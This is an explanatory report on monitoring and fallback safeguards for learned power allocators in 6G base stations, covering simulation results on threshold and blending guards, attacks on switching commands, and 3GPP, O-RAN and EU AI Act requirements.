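An alarm helps only if the correction arrives soon enough. Kumar (2026) tested this in *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G*, using a simplified simulation of a single cell. Conditions changed just as a new controller took over from a trusted one, and Kumar repeated the test with 150 different new controllers. Each score is the total shortfall in service below its target after the change, so lower is better.

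Keeping the new controller in all cases gave an average score of 47.02, where lower is better. Returning to the old controller once performance crossed a threshold lowered the score to 20.53. Blending the two controllers' outputs, with less weight on the new one when the system became unstable, lowered it to 7.57. Delaying the corrective commands by five control steps removed nearly all the benefit of the threshold method, raising its score to 46.29. Blending degraded more gradually, to 34.97 with a delay of five steps and 44.38 with a delay of 40. The control steps have no fixed duration, so the results cannot be used to set a deadline in milliseconds.

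Blending works well for power allocation. A guard can mix the network's power for each user with equal power as

$$\rho_k=\big(\rho_k^{\text{net}}\big)^{w}\big(\rho_k^{\text{eq}}\big)^{1-w},\qquad0\le w\le1,$$

and lower $w$ as confidence in the network falls. Because the max-product problem is convex in the logarithms of the powers, the mixture always stays within the budget, and its objective is never below that of the worse of the two allocations.

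The guard avoids command delays by running next to the allocator. An alarm from a distant management system takes longer and may not arrive, so Kumar recommends that each node keep a non-AI fallback that it can switch to without outside help. For example, a base station can switch to equal power allocation after a timeout.

An operator also has to prevent rapid switching between the neural network and the fallback. Huang and colleagues suggest hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for leaving a state and returning to it, though they describe its design as an open challenge. For example, a base station could fall back when the hourly average of $D$ drops below zero, and return to the network only after $D$ has stayed above 0.5 dB for a day while the network runs in the background.

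Attackers can also target the switching mechanism. Kumar notes that a forged command to fall back only removes the benefit of the neural network, while a forged command to switch to another neural network could select a worse one. If an attacker blocks a genuine command, a faulty neural network stays in control. False monitoring data can cause the system itself to issue the wrong command, so those data need the same protection as the allocator's inputs.

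### What 3GPP requires

3GPP's rules for managing AI models cover monitoring, switching and fallback, but they don't list power allocation as a use. *AI/ML for Mobile Networks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that 3GPP defined the operations for selecting, activating, deactivating and switching models, and for falling back to a conventional method, in Release 18 of its standards. Release 19 added binding specifications for models that run on one side of the radio link. Work on Release 20, which covers models split between the phone and the base station, will continue through 2027.

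3GPP's *38.300v19.3.0* covers three AI features for the radio link: beam management, channel prediction and positioning. A separate part covers AI within the network, with energy saving, load balancing, mobility, network slicing, and coverage and capacity optimisation as examples. Neither list includes power allocation, but the second is not exhaustive, so a learned allocator could still fall under that part. It would then need training, validation and testing before deployment, but the algorithms and models themselves are outside 3GPP's scope.

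3GPP makes the network responsible for monitoring. When a beam-management model runs on the network side, the base station calculates its performance, and the phone is not notified of any decision to switch the model off. For models on the phone, *Introduction of AI/ML for NR Air interface feature in TS38.300* (2025), a draft 3GPP change to the same specification, has the phone report when a function no longer applies, and the network should then deactivate that function.

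The management rules are closer to what an operator of M1 would need. ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2025), the European edition of a 3GPP specification, provides for testing a model in an emulated network before live use. Once the model is running, the management system compares its outputs with network measurements and can deactivate, retrain or replace it. The operator can set how often these comparisons happen and supplies the performance targets. Kumar adds that 3GPP's plans for switching and fallback set no time limit. So a supplier's claim to follow these rules does not establish how accurate an allocator is or how fast it falls back.

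Emulation also depends on realistic channels. In Gao and colleagues' tests on channel feedback, networks trained on one simulator's channels did much worse on another's until they were trained further. An emulator that uses the same simulator as the training data would not reveal this weakness. Ye and colleagues suggest that future standards may need to specify the conditions in which a model is valid, how it indicates uncertainty and how it works alongside conventional algorithms.

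### O-RAN safeguards and the EU AI Act

The O-RAN Alliance safeguards that Gajjar and colleagues list control which software runs and which data it can change. A correctly signed application can still allocate power badly, but the safeguards are useful for protecting the guard. An operator can give the guard separate access rights so that a compromised allocator cannot change the measured gains, the alarm thresholds or the log.

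The EU AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, which includes public mobile networks. Recital 55 describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function, such as fire alarm controls in a cloud computing centre. A learned power allocator is probably not a safety component, because its purpose is to raise data rates and a mobile network cannot transmit without some power allocation.

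The Act's general definition, however, is wider and includes components whose failure endangers health or safety. An allocator whose failure could cut off emergency calls might meet this definition, so an operator whose network carries such calls should take legal advice. Falling back to equal power would reduce the danger, but the allocator might still meet the definition.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists itself, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.
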